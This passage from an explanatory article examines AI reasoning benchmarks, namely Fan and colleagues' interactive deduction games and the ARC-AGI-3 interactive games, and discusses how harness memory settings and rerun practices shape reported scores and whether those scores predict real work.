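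Each game is also labeled deductive, inductive or abductive. Fan and colleagues report that deduction was the easiest for every model, but in games about sets, three of the four models in their detailed results did better at induction than at deduction. Games with different labels also differ in other ways, so a low score on abduction may only mean those games were harder.

### Changing one condition at a time

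The benchmark is more revealing when the game stays the same and its conditions change. It starts with the plain game, then adds two layers of tests. The first, called contextual robustness, changes the wording or surrounding text without changing the underlying problem. The second, called metacognitive adaptation, tests whether a model can revise a belief and recognise which evidence it needs. The table shows the percentage of games solved, with the story version averaged over the five levels.

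| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek 3.2 | Qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain game | 74.2 | 49.2 | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| Same problem told as a story | 69.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| Irrelevant text added | 70.3 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 40.3 |
| Previous game left in the conversation | 77.5 | 49.7 | 45.8 | 44.4 |
| One false answer, later corrected | 57.6 | 36.7 | 40.2 | 36.0 |
| All the evidence given at the start | 70.8 | 54.8 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
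| Only the evidence the model chose to keep | 48.9 | 37.9 | 18.2 | 33.0 |

Describing the network as a group of patients who may have infected one another did little harm to performance, and in most cases adding irrelevant text did little harm either. Leaving an earlier game in the conversation helped slightly. The earlier game may have served as an example of the required format, which would explain why Gemini, which made the most formatting errors, gained the most.

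Giving the models all the evidence raised or lowered their scores by less than 6 points. If choosing good questions had been the main difficulty, the scores should have risen much more. The models seem to have struggled more with using the evidence than with finding it, although a long list of answers may create its own difficulties.

The false answer caused larger drops, which Fan and colleagues interpret as a failure to update beliefs. But some models may have submitted their answers before receiving the correction. The program answers the model's second question falsely and, according to the published procedure, sends the correction with its reply to the next question, so a model that submits its answer after two questions never receives the correction. The models that normally used the fewest turns also lost the most, from 17 points for Gemini to 5 for DeepSeek, which is consistent with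 this explanation. With only four models, though, that pattern could be a coincidence.

The last row also needs care, because part of the drop could come from models misunderstanding the task. Suppose the hidden number is 3, and the evidence is that it is odd, that it is greater than 2 and that it equals 3. Any one of these facts can be removed without changing the answer, but not all three. A model that listed every fact it could do without might be right about each one and still fail once the researchers removed them together. Still, models discarded between 62% and 83% of the evidence on average, which was clearly too much.

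### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games with no stated goals. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It has to discover what its actions do, work out the goal and reach it. One game resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols.

The designers tried to exclude prior knowledge by leaving out words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels, beginning with an easy one, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A program making random moves must fail to complete any level after the first, even with a million moves.

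A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If the baseline is 40, a model that finishes in 35 actions meets it, while one that takes 80 completes the level but scores lower. A score of 100% means meeting the baseline on every level of every game. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can plan at length between moves without lowering its score.

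An average person would score well below 100%, because anyone who takes longer than the median or gives up loses marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### A test of reasoning or of memory?

The best model scored 0.51% at launch. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Much of this rise came from a change in the harness.

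In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest scores in the standard harness, shown here beside each model's higher score.

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
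|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads in one column and Astra in the other. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting, but 96.7% when it used the adapter with reasoning turned off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's best adapter score, 99.9%, with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness.

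OpenAI had demonstrated the effect in July by testing GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two harnesses. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted its oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. The model had to work out the game again at each move, and scored 13.3%. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material.

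This makes it harder to diagnose faulty reasoning from recorded moves. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that models abandoned correct ideas or held on to wrong ones. But a replay shows the same move whether a model abandoned a correct idea because it reasoned badly or because the harness had deleted the reasoning that supported it.

François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, told The Decoder that memory settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test. That rule excludes systems such as Schema, a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test its predictions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports reaching about 99% without retraining the models. However, when a game scored below 80, the team reran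 it with another model or setting and kept the better result.

Good note-taking can also make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a compressed open model that stored confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files. Without training on the test games, it scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a separate competition that limited computing power.

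ARC Prize says the benchmark tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. All four, along with memory, affect a single score, so a low score doesn't show which of them failed.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't reliably show what a model can't do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

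A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee good work either. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both score close to 100% on it with memory features. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Interactive games seem to measure something that fixed puzzles miss. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where models infer a rule from a few examples, but 72.4% and 2.6% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's results table doesn't list the harness, so different memory settings may explain some of that gap.

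Neither Yue and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested whether their scores predict performance on other tasks. Researchers could test this by having models diagnose faults for a helpdesk, for example, and checking whether the best questioners in the games also find the faults soonest. They would need to compare models of similar general ability, since a stronger model will probably do better at both. The earlier *Sokoban* experiment provides more direct evidence about transfer between tasks, because training on one game improved other planning tasks but not mathematics.

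### What a person would add

In these tasks, the answers usually come from a source that has the solution and responds in a fixed form. But a person asking for help may not know what is wrong, may misunderstand a question or may change their mind halfway through. The web-page test imitates a customer with a vague request, but its judge has a picture of the finished page and never asks what a question means.

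A model that asks a program a bad question, such as whether a bed is a piece of furniture, loses only one round, while a person might also lose patience or start to doubt that the model has understood. GameArena's players could be confused, careless or dishonest, which made its scores harder to interpret but also tested whether a model could cope with such people. The players also kept supplying new secrets, whereas without players, researchers have to write and protect new puzzles themselves. ARC-AGI-3 uses people's performance to set the standard for the number of moves, but the model never has to understand a person.
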